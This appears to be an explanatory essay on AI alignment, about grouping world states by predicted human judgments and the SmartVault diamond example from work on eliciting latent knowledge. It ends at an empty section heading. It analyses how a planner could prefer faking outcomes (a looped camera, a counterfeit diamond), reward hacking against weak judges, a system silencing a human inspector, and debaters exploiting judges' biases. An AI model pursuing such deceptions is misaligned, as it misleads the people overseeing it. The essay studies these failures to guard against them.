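# Grouping World States by Predicted Human Judgments: Why Real Outcomes and Convincing Fakes Get the Same Label

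## Grouping world states by the human judgments they predict

A utility function assigns a number to every way the world could turn out, and a planner that uses one picks the actions whose predicted results score highest. An artificial agent's utility function is defined over its model of the world, which consists of a set of possible world states, with rules for how one state follows another and for what an observer would perceive in each. A world state here means a full description of how things are, including facts that nobody ever observes. An agent that learns will sooner or later replace its model with a better one that has different states, and the old utility function assigns no numbers to those new states.

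One way to carry the utility function over to the new model is to group the model's states by the human evaluations they predict and give each group the value that people would give it. But a counterfeit that would fool the evaluators completely predicts the same evaluations as the real thing, so the two share a group, and no utility function on the groups can rank one above the other. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have run into this difficulty in several forms and disagree about the remedy.

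### Why a utility function needs translating

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) used the name "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent's goal refers to one ontology (its inventory of what exists) and its beliefs now refer to another. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping some region of space at a given temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, atoms may not appear in it at all, and the goal would then no longer refer to anything in the model.

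The LessWrong reference page *ontology identification* gives a clearer example, an agent meant to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. Its programmers know only atomic physics, so they define diamond as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. Then the agent learns nuclear physics. It is common sense that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, but according to the page, nobody has a formula for that piece of common sense. Restricting the agent to atomic physics would be worse, because an agent that can only consider universes made of atoms would explain its quantum experiments by supposing that a giant atomic computer simulates quantum physics and feeds the result to its webcam. It would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer.

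De Blanc's remedy starts from a map between models. If U assigns values to the states of the old ontology O₀, and φ maps each state of the new ontology O₁ to a state of O₀ or a probability distribution over several, then U∘φ (applying φ, then U) assigns values to the new states. These values depend on φ, which de Blanc chose together with a map in the reverse direction so that each model could stand in for the other as closely as possible in the effects of actions and in sensor readings.

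He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells and perceives only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five cells. A simple search found a φ that maps the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one and splits the new middle cell about evenly between the two old inner cells. The translated goal is still to stand at the right end, which is what most people would have said.

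No position in that corridor gives a misleading sensor reading, though. If we add one where the sensors read "right end" although the agent is somewhere else, the sensor part of the criterion favors mapping it to the old goal state, because that is the only state in the old model that gives this reading. The new position then gets the goal state's utility unless the part of the criterion about the effects of actions more strongly favors a different mapping.

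De Blanc also considered avoiding the problem by defining goals in terms of sensor readings. Readings come from an alphabet that stays the same however the model changes, so such a goal never needs translating. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealisation of a universal agent, has a goal of this kind, because it maximises what arrives on a reward channel. De Blanc rejected this option because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that people care about, and an agent may seek to manipulate it. For example, *ontology identification* points out that if AIXI were given the goal of receiving pictures of diamonds, it could build a device that seizes its webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds.

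*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) instead defines utility on the environment model that the agent learns, so that agents do not delude themselves in this way. This reconnects utility to the world, but somebody must again specify how to pick out the right objects in a model that the agent built for itself.

Human judgments look like a good compromise. The list of possible verdicts stays fixed when the model changes, just as the sensor alphabet does. Any good enough model of a world with people in it will predict what those people would say. A verdict also draws on what people understand about diamonds, health, or whatever else is at stake, so nobody has to write that understanding down in the vocabulary of an unfamiliar model. In practice, people can produce thousands of verdicts for a machine-learning system to train on.

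Grouping states this way does require finding the judge in the new model. *Ontology identification* raises this point against asking the programmers: an agent whose definition of "programmer" mentions carbon atoms may look at a world of quantum fields and find no programmers in it. Tying the judgment to something recorded, such as a button press, makes the target easier to locate but puts it at the far end of a long causal chain. *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes such a chain for a system that learns about strawberries from labelled examples. A farm grows the strawberry, one user carries it to a pedestal, and a second user sees it, classifies it and presses the button. The labels record the last link, but the people who collected them care about something several links earlier. Anything that leads to the same button presses fits the labels equally well.

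### The grouping and what survives it

Write s and s′ for two world states and J for the judgment, say "safe" or "not safe". The two states share a group exactly when

P(J = j | s) = P(J = j | s′) for every possible judgment j.

This is a coarse-graining, a division of states into groups whose members are treated as the same. Its target, the variable the grouping must let us predict, is J. The rule uses probabilities because a tired guard and a fresh one can judge the same scene differently. J doesn't have to be a judgment, and Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, define the same grouping for any input and output. They note that the philosopher Wesley Salmon had arrived at it earlier, under the name "statistical relevance basis", while trying to explain what causation is.

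A summary of the state is sufficient for J if someone who knows the summary could not predict J any better by learning the full state. Group membership is sufficient by construction, because all the states in a group give J the same probabilities. It is also minimal, meaning that no coarser grouping is sufficient, and an argument from *Quantifying Self-Organization in Cyclic Cellular Automata* shows why. If two states share a group in any other sufficient grouping, they must give J the same probabilities, because otherwise learning which of them obtains would improve the prediction. The two states are then in the same judgment group as well. Each group in a sufficient grouping therefore lies within a single judgment group. Statisticians call the coarsest sufficient summary the minimal sufficient statistic.

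Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, use entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, to reach the same result for the case where the input is the past of a random process and the target is its future. A mixture of two different probability distributions has more entropy than the two have on average, so a grouping that combines states with different predictions loses accuracy. They also prove that the minimal grouping is unique, except for the names of the groups and the treatment of states with probability zero.

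The grouping fully succeeds if the only goal is to predict J. Let U be the utility function that people would endorse if they could see everything. A function V on the groups can reproduce U only if U has the same value for all states within each group. If s and s′ share a group but U(s) = 1 and U(s′) = 0, any V must be wrong about at least one of them, because its only input is the group and it therefore assigns both states the same value.

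A weaker condition is enough in some settings. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) studies agents that merge two states when the value of each available action, assuming optimal play afterwards, differs between them by at most a small amount ε. An agent that plans on the merged states still acts nearly optimally in the original ones. This guarantee depends on grouping states by value. Grouping them by predicted judgment does not limit how much values can differ within a group, and a good enough fake can put states with the highest and lowest possible values in the same group.

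### The diamond vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the standard illustration. A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond with so many sensors and actuators that its owners cannot operate them by hand, so they build an AI system to do it. One part of the system takes the camera's recent footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries them out. People look at predicted footage and say whether the result seems good. A second model learns to predict their evaluations, and the system searches for the actions with the best predicted evaluation.

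The owners cannot follow the actions, which may be very complicated, so they judge a plan by how its outcome looks. A plan that replaces the diamond with a copy or tampers with the camera can look just as good as one that stops the thieves.

Some invented numbers make the problem easier to inspect. Let there be four states, with the following probabilities before any clever planning takes place.

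| World state | Prior probability | Chance of the verdict "safe" | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real diamond on the pedestal | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Pedestal visibly empty | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Glass fake on the pedestal | 0.006 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Diamond stolen, camera looped | 0.004 | 0.95 | 0 |

The empty pedestal forms one group, and the other three states form a second because "safe" has a probability of 0.95 in each. Knowing the group predicts the verdict as well as knowing the full state, because either leaves 0.27 bits of uncertainty about the verdict. Putting all four states in one group would leave 0.57 bits.

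The grouping also looks nearly perfect as a basis for values. The group that looks safe has a total probability of 0.91, of which 0.90 belongs to the real diamond, so its average value is 0.90/0.91, or about 0.989. Anyone who used the group to bet on the diamond would do very well.

Unlike someone placing a bet, a planner can choose the state. Suppose, again with invented figures, that keeping the real diamond safe costs 0.20 in units of value, having a glass copy made costs 0.05, and looping the camera costs 0.01. A planner that values the whole group at 0.989 gives these plans net scores of 0.789, 0.939 and 0.979, so it loops the camera. The true net values are 0.80, −0.05 and −0.01, so the chosen plan leaves the owners worse off than if they had an empty pedestal and had spent nothing. Replacing 0.989 with any other number would not change the ranking, because the planner assigns the same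 value to all three outcomes and ranks the plans only by cost.

Fakes are rare within the group, about one in ninety, because a convincing fake takes work to produce. Christiano and colleagues make this point about a camera that faces a moving picture instead of the real scene. The picture could show almost anything, and it shows normal life only if somebody went to great trouble to make it do so. An optimiser searching for plans that look good can do that work, so the prior of 0.01 applies only to a vault in which nothing is searching for such plans.

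Asking more people doesn't help either if they all look at the same footage. Suppose ten guards reach their verdicts independently given the footage. The chance that all ten say "safe" is 0.95 to the tenth power, about 0.60, in each of the three states. Every other pattern of verdicts also has the same probability in all three states, so predicting all ten judgments groups the states exactly as predicting one did.

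The definition requires exactly equal probabilities, so it would separate the two states if the looped footage drew "safe" with probability 0.949 instead of 0.95. Such a small gap matters very little. Detecting it from the verdicts alone would take at least tens of thousands of verdicts on each state. Methods that trade accuracy for simplicity would also merge the states again. The information-bottleneck method, which Shalizi and Crutchfield compare with the exact grouping, gives up a small amount of predictive information whenever doing so saves enough complexity. The gap could also favour the fake. A glass copy with better polish than the original might draw "safe" with probability 0.97, and a planner that favours the higher chance of a "safe" verdict would then prefer the copy even if it cost as much as the diamond.

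### What a further target adds

The obvious repair is to make the grouping predict something besides the verdict, such as the result of a scratch test that the judges do not see. Diamond is very hard, so suppose the real diamond passes with probability 0.99 and each of the other states passes with probability 0.01, independently of the verdict once the state is given. The model only has to predict the result, so nobody has to run the test each time. The probability of "safe" together with a pass is now 0.95 × 0.99, about 0.94, for the real diamond, and 0.95 × 0.01, a little under 0.01, for the glass fake and for the looped camera. The real diamond now has its own group, the two fakes stay together, and the empty pedestal keeps its own group. All the states in each group now have the same value, so the utility function still works.

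Now suppose the search procedure finds a better counterfeit, a stone hard enough to pass the scratch test as often as diamond does. Its prior probability of 0.001 comes out of the glass fake's 0.006, leaving the glass fake with 0.005.

| World state | Chance of "safe" | Chance of passing | Group by verdict | Group by verdict and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real diamond | 0.95 | 0.99 | A | A1 |
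| Hard fake | 0.95 | 0.99 | A | A1 |
| Glass fake | 0.95 | 0.01 | A | A2 |
| Stolen, camera looped | 0.95 | 0.01 | A | A2 |
| Visibly empty | 0.02 | 0.01 | B | B |

The hard fake returns to the same group as the diamond. The group's average value is now 0.900/0.901, or about 0.999, up from 0.989. If the penalty is 0.10 for making the hard fake and 0.20 for guarding the diamond, the planner chooses the fake.

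The test still helped by removing the plans that cost 0.05 and 0.01, which left 0.10 as the lowest cost of a deception. If the hard fake had cost 0.30, the planner would have guarded the diamond, and the mixed group would have done no harm. A grouping can therefore be good enough in practice even if it contains a fake, as long as the fake costs more than the real outcome. Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install many independent sensors for roughly this reason, but they do not want to depend on it. Whether it works is an empirical accident, and it may fail once systems become sophisticated enough. They also think it is dangerous and unstable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

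What happened with the scratch test happens with any second target K. If two states give the same probabilities to every combination of J and K, then adding those probabilities up over the values of K shows that they give the same probabilities to J alone:

P(J = j | s) = Σₖ P(J = j, K = k | s).

So states that share a group under the joint target always shared one under J. Adding a target can split groups but never merge them, so the new grouping refines the old one, and any utility function that worked on the old groups still works on the new ones. Shalizi and Crutchfield give an example in *Computational Mechanics*. Two histories of a process may lead to the same predictions for the next several steps but different predictions after that. A grouping that has to predict only those steps merges the two histories, while one that has to predict the whole future keeps them separate.

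The refinement result is silent on which groups split. For a real state r and a fake f that already predict the same judgments, the joint target separates them only if

P(K = k | J = j, r) ≠ P(K = k | J = j, f)

for some k and some judgment j that can occur. In words, K has to carry news about the difference between r and f to someone who has already heard the verdict. The scratch test does this for glass and fails to for the hard fake. An eleventh guard in front of the same screen fails for all of them.

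It matters that the prediction target is joint. Suppose two alarms each ring half the time in both of two states, but ring independently in the first state and always together in the second. A grouping that has to predict each alarm separately merges the states, but one that has to predict the pair splits them, because the probability that exactly one alarm rings is one half in the first state and zero in the second. Tampering can produce this kind of correlation when one cause upsets several instruments at once.

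Christiano and colleagues list histories in which the recordings would show happy, healthy people, but not for the usual reason. The recorded data may not come from the camera. The camera may point at a moving picture of a person, at an automaton, or at an actor who has learned to look happy. In the most extreme case, the original people are still there, but tiny computers control some of their neurons. Checking the cable would expose substituted data but not a moving picture, and a second camera at another angle might expose the picture but not the actor.

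If the grouping had to predict the entire state, every state would have its own group. No fake would share a group with the real outcome, and every utility function could still be expressed in terms of the groups. But the translation would accomplish nothing, because someone would still have to assign a value to each state of a model that no human can read. The human judgments were supposed to supply those values. Even a modest split leaves some of this work undone. In the vault, A1 and A2 receive identical verdicts, and the owners know that A1 is the good one only because they know something about diamonds and scratching. If the extra target had been an unfamiliar quantity deep inside the model, they would have had two groups that both look safe and no idea which to prefer. A useful target has to separate the outcome from its fakes in a way that lets people tell which is which.

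### Predictors and reporters

The looped camera and the real diamond are different states in the model, and the system may well be able to tell them apart. To predict that the footage will show a diamond after a theft, the system must have worked out somewhere that the camera will stop showing the room. The grouping then discards this distinction. This is why Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the system than add cameras to the building. If the owners could ask whether the footage shows what is really in the room, an honest "no" would let them reject the plan, even if they never learned how the trick worked.

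Their vocabulary for this has become standard. The predictor is the learned model that forecasts observations, such as what the camera will show. Its work can be divided into two steps, inferring what is happening and then turning the result into predicted footage. The reporter is an added component trained to answer questions from the predictor's internal state, so it shares the first step. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting the reporter to give answers that the predictor's own computation supports.

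To see what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the humans each make inferences with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which arrows show which ones depend on which. The two nets can have different variables. The human net may have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net may have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The reporter has to fill in the human variables, and two very different methods of doing so would perform well in training.

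A direct translator computes each human variable from the predictor's variables. To locate the diamond, it searches the points in space for the diamond and picks the matching human description. It fills in what the human *should* believe, given everything the predictor has worked out. A human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, runs the human's reasoning on them, and fills in what the human *would* believe after watching.

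In the vault, the human simulator answers "safe" for the real diamond, the glass fake, the hard fake and the looped camera, because all of them lead a viewer to the same conclusion. Grouping states by its answers therefore reproduces the judgment groups. A direct translator that draws on an accurate predictor answers "yes" to "is the diamond in the room?" for the real diamond and "no" for the other four states. Grouping by its answers puts the hard fake in the correct group without any test of hardness. The owners can also tell which group is the good one, because the answers are in their own terms.

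However, training may not produce the translator. Suppose the owners train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be certain of the truth, and hope that it generalises to the hard ones. In the simple cases, people would believe what they should believe, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss (the measure of error that training reduces).

If a few labels are wrong, the data favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Among a thousand cases drawn from the vault's original prior and labelled by verdict, about ten will be fakes, and nine or ten of those will be labelled "safe". The direct translator is penalised for correctly answering "no" on them, while the human simulator reproduces the error. The reporter was meant to supply the missing target, but its training labels come from the same judgments that merged the states in the first place.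 A later theorem on feedback about answers sharpens this worry considerably.

The grouping therefore has to predict something besides human judgments, and proposals differ on what that should be. One option is the verdicts people would give with more time, better instruments or AI assistance, in the hope that these would expose fakes. Another is what the judge sees and believes, treated separately from what is true. A third is whatever the predictor's internal state already implies. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge) examines how to separate predictions that the diamond will actually remain from predictions that it will only appear to. This suggests looking at how the measurements were produced, and treating measurement tampering as a research problem in its own right. A further proposal uses variables that leave traces in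 many separate parts of the world, on the idea that a forger would have to alter every trace. Each proposal has its own hard fake to deal with, a worthless state that also matches the good one on the new target and takes no more effort to produce than the planner will accept.

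## Improving the judgments until fakes show

The least disruptive remedy is to keep human judgment as the target and improve the conditions under which people judge. The vault's owners could give the guards more instruments, ask for the verdict a year later, get it from whoever staged the trick, or provide AI assistants that point out what the guards missed. Each improved verdict is another target that can split groups. People can also interpret these verdicts directly, unlike a scratch test or an unfamiliar quantity inside the model. If better-informed guards call one group "safe" and the other "not safe", nobody has to work out which group to prefer.

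Christiano and colleagues mention cameras that watch each other, so that a thief must tamper with all of them at once. They also mention using a person as an additional sensor, someone who visits the vault and writes a report. The visitor will expose a camera playing looped footage unless the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself. They worry most about this case.

### Waiting for the consequences

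Many fakes fail with time. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, a robber steals a diamond and puts up a fake screen to hide the theft, but the screen later rips. On the day of the theft, people give the same verdict as they would for a real diamond, but after the rip they don't. A model that predicts the later verdict must therefore separate the two states, as long as it gives the rip a reasonable probability. The owners don't have to wait for that verdict each time they choose a plan, because the model predicts it, but somebody has to wait for the verdicts that train the model.

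If the verdict is due in a year, a planner that wants to fake the outcome needs a screen that lasts a year. That may take so much effort that honest guarding becomes the better plan. Plans that change the judges are harder to deal with, because by the time of the verdict the judges have lived with the consequences. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. Five years after watching it, the viewer decides that paperclips are great and devotes his time to making them. He is sincere and can find nothing wrong with how he reached this view, but his approval is poor evidence that the plan was good.

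They sketch two defences. One is to have people in one possible future evaluate a different one, so that a plan gains nothing by making the people in its own future easy to please. The other is to compare many futures that looked equally good to the viewer beforehand, such as those in which he watches other advertisements. In almost all of them he thinks a world full of paperclips is a bad outcome, so a future in which he thinks otherwise looks suspicious, even if nobody knows how the advertisement works. Both defences need an AI system that honestly answers questions about those futures, so they assume that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge has already been solved.

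Some people will object that a difference does not matter if no judgment could ever register it. Christiano and colleagues accept a version of this. If tiny machines in Bob's brain influence his neurons in a way that looks random, and he says "7" when asked for a random number, they do not require a reporter to mention the machines. A stolen diamond is different because its owners understand what it means for the diamond to be gone and would change their verdict if they found out. If a plan killed everyone and left recordings of happy people, the deaths would matter even though no judgment would register them. The objection is reasonable if it concerns the verdicts people would give if they knew all the facts, but nobody knows how to collect those verdicts.

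### Three ways to build better labels

Christiano and colleagues consider three strategies for producing labels that favour the direct translator, the reporter that puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. For each strategy, they look for a bad reporter that would fit the new labels equally well.

The first strategy is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people who watch the footage, and then label what happened. Suppose a person could find a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of three and exploits one. An observer thinks of three others, sees no sign of them, and calls the diamond safe, but the operator labels it as gone. The original human simulator imitates the observer, so training now penalizes it for getting this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

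However, the observer would have understood the trick if the operator had explained it. Another bad reporter can therefore replace the simulator. It still reasons with human concepts, but much more thoroughly than any observer, and it checks for all hundred weaknesses. It may miss a trick that is too hard to find, but then the direct translator should miss it too. The predictor can foresee that the footage will look normal only if it has identified weakness 9 itself, and if it has not, the translator has nothing to report. So no training case favours the translator any more. The two reporters differ only later, when the system finds an attack outside human concepts. For example, it might use a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to anyone who does not know the physics.

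The second strategy uses AI to teach people the missing physics. In debate, AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. Iterated amplification repeatedly breaks down a hard task until the parts are small enough for people to evaluate directly. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such methods work and that the assistants describe their findings honestly. An operator with this help could stage the transistor attack and label it correctly, and a reporter limited to the old human concepts would then get that case wrong.

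Its replacement uses the best concepts that people and their assistants can reach with the available computing power. It misses any attack that depends on something the predictor learned but the assisted researchers did not. The predictor learned by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, and this training never required it to explain what it learned. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, with a system that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the second would need much more computing power to train.

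Imitative generalization, the third strategy, uses gradient descent to improve people's model of the world. It learns to predict what forecasts people, with AI assistants, would make after adopting each possible change to that model. It then searches for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people consider improbable. People adopt the improved model, use it to operate the vault, and label the results. If the search works as well as the predictor's training did, people's knowledge becomes as good as the predictor's, which defeats the reporter that was limited to what assisted research could discover.

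But the best forecasting model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", a case of ontology mismatch. People who adopted it could forecast the footage very well but still be able to label only the footage. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing us the code that simulates our universe, along with a program that turns it into video. They suggest that we might eventually see how the code relates to familiar objects, perhaps after a few years, and that the right correspondence might be obvious once we found it. But they cannot yet say how people would recognise it in every case, and a naive search for it might find a human simulator again.

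### Why the cost limit matters

If computing power were unlimited, the counterexample to assisted research would fail. People and their assistants could continue until they had learned everything the predictor had learned, and a reporter that used their concepts would recognise every attack represented in the predictor. Christiano and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the honest system take only a little more computation to train than the same system without any safeguard, and run about as fast. These limits also rule out spending years on the aliens' code whenever someone trains a new predictor.

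They impose it because of competition. If AI systems that carry out incomprehensible plans turn out to be very effective, people will have strong incentives to build them, and a safe version that costs many times as much would do little to change that.

The counterexample to assisted research therefore shows that nobody can guarantee good enough judgments *at a competitive price*. It doesn't rule them out for an owner with one very important thing to protect, who might gladly pay ten times as much. How much the extra money would help depends on how much more work it takes to explain a piece of knowledge than to learn it for prediction. Christiano and colleagues claim only that a large gap is plausible, and they allow that someone might find a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can.

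Their method also rejects a strategy once they can describe one coherent case in which it fails, even an unlikely one. More optimistic people reply that reporters trained on easy questions may answer hard questions honestly, and that the troublesome mismatch between human and machine concepts may never arise. They also reply that the problem may affect only superintelligent systems. Debate and similar methods would then be good enough to supervise weaker systems, and those systems could help solve the rest of the problem.

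Christiano and colleagues fear that methods that work for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, without clear warning or time to develop new ones. Their practical advice, however, is close to the optimists'. They would use debate and amplification as much as possible, and they think that combining these with deliberately tricky cases may have a good chance of catching many bad reporters. They consider these methods, much like extra sensors, sensible to have but not to depend on.

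### Experiments with assisted judges

The optimists' second reply is partly testable. If it is right, assistance should make judges more accurate, and they should stay accurate when someone trains a system to win their approval.

Carro, Mester and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Participants chose which of two statements about an obscure scientific or technological development was true, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half of them started with a false general belief about the topic. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which could be the false one. An earlier paper, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), compared debate and consultancy on claims about COVID-19, using judges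 with either mainstream or sceptical views.

| Experiment | Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
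| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% |

In Carro and colleagues' comparison, the debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points below the consultancy group, and below the 50% expected from guessing. The COVID-19 result is easier to interpret because mainstream judges started at almost the same level in both conditions (64.2% before debate and 63.4% before consultancy). They finished 15 points apart.

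Voting probably helped because many of the judges could partly see a difference and made different mistakes about it. Voting would not help ten guards watching the same looped footage, because none of them could see any difference between it and live footage.

Debate helped AI judges less consistently. Carro and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to about 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

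*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In the study, one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another copy of that model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with consultancy, this setup raised a combined score for recognising right and wrong solutions by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. The judges that benefited approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones hardly any more often.

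In all three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The first feature resembles the condition for splitting a group, since a critic who knows no more than the judge gives the judge no new information. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

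A debater can also exploit the judge's weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) includes 196 explanations that human judges wrote for debates in which one side used a biased argument. The judges sided with that debater in 121 cases (62%). They tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical evidence, although the samples were small. Banning false statements would not be enough to prevent this kind of influence, because the framing of true evidence can also affect how a judge interprets it, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes.

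These experiments mostly leave out the search for whatever the judge will accept, which makes fakes common in the vault. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) added that search by training a model on math problems with rewards from a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. In the other condition, the model also learned to act as a critic and earned rewards for persuading the judge that solutions were wrong. The judge's verdicts then tracked the truth for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model rewarded based on the true answers.

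This is the most encouraging result for assisted judgment, because the critic helped most when training pushed hardest against the judge. The result depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the designers restrict them. The limit also prevents the critic from giving longer explanations that might help.

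Better judges may still make too many errors to train an honest reporter. If training takes 10,000 examples, Christiano and colleagues want an error rate well below one in 10,000, because wrong labels favour a human simulator. They suggest having an AI critic list the ways a judge might be wrong, then training only on cases where the judge remains confident. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts that participants gave with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts remained. Experts would surely do better than these participants, who were laypeople facing unfamiliar topics, but their error rate would have to be several orders of magnitude below 25%.

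The vault also differs from many debate experiments in what the judge can check. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most of the positive findings come from settings in which the debaters have reference material that the judge cannot see. The vault's owners lack information too, but a debater who knows about the transistor attack may have nothing to show them that they would understand, whereas a debater with a text can show the judge the decisive passage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also reports no documented case of a leading AI company using methods of this kind in production.

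### Training on a description of the judge

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, try to improve judgments without finding better evaluators. Each training example describes the evaluator whose feedback the model will receive, including that evaluator's flaws. When people later use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training data, and the researchers hope the model will behave as that evaluator would want.

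In their first experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on political texts written from four partisan perspectives, with each text labelled by perspective. They then tested it with the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training. The model treated opposing political requests even-handedly in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same texts without labels. Before this training, the model had scored 82.0% with the same "unbiased" instruction, although it also refused requests more often. Training on the biased texts without labels thus lowered the score by about 32 points, and adding labels reduced that loss by 15 points. The labels are useful to someone who has only biased data, but this result is no reason to train on such data when better data is available. An AI model from the same family as the one that wrote the training texts graded the answers, so the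 grades may favour that family's style.

The second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Qwen2.5-7B had to mark a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem as correct or incorrect. It received 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing with one, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was. The label gave this suggestibility, which ranged from 33% to 100% in training. When Harris and colleagues set it to 0% for the test, the model agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Three of the nine training runs failed, leaving the model close to its original behaviour.

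The reward scheme helps to explain the improvement. Agreeing with a wrong answer earned 1 point on average, the same as correcting it, so becoming more honest would not have raised the reward of the model without labels. The labels showed when correcting earned more points, as it did with about half of the evaluators in training. A label of 0% therefore extended a pattern the model had already seen. To do the same for the vault, the owners would need judges of varying quality, some of whom see through some fakes, and the model would have to extend the pattern to fakes that deceive all of them.

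Harris and colleagues consider the objection that a model may use the label only to infer which real evaluator is judging, and may ignore descriptions of evaluators that could not exist. They expect even hypothetical descriptions to influence the model to some extent, but they are uncertain. In the vault example, the label would have to describe an evaluator no fake can deceive, and the model would have learned that no such evaluator has ever looked at the footage.

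## Modelling what the judge sees and believes

A designer can also leave the judge fallible and correct for the mistakes afterwards. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and people judged its attempts from video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers thought it had grasped the ball and approved. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest crediting such approval to what the viewers believed had happened. The viewers thought they were approving a grasp, so the reward should go to grasping and not to hovering in front of the ball.

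On this view, a verdict is evidence about values only if we know what the judge observed and inferred. The grouping is based on the variables in the judge's own picture of the world, such as where the diamond is, instead of on the verdict. Two states that get the same verdict belong in different groups if the diamond is present in only one of them.

### The pointers problem

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place, but the person doesn't notice it in the pictures and ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. The pictures of other worlds include news broadcasts showing mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings to stay out of the news.

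Wentworth explains this by saying that people value latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Trees and other people's happiness are latent because eyes and ears only supply light and sound. Even an ideal reasoner has to choose actions by their *expected* utility, which depends on the reasoner's information, so an observer can't learn anything about errors in that information from the choices. The observer also can't learn from someone's choices how much they value the happiness of strangers whom those choices will never affect.

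Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures would help only if they could predict what the actions do. They may lack the time or an accurate enough model of the world, and some actions may not fit into their model. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which might not have fit into a premodern thinker's model.

A second difficulty is that a latent variable may correspond to nothing outside the model that contains it. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but an accurate model of the world contains no ghosts. Wentworth's pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another model, a person's latent variables correspond to, and what "correspond" means. An AI that adopts the person's model may make bad predictions, while an AI that uses a better model may run into the ontological crisis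 de Blanc described.

Some concepts seem to carry over between different models of the world. Wentworth expects that an alien with a very different model could still recognise trees as a repeating pattern, because examining one tree gives information about others. Natural latents, variables that can be read from several parts of the world, are meant to make this idea precise. The work on judges' beliefs mostly assumes that concepts correspond between models, and examines what can be learned about values from a judge who sees too little.

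### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

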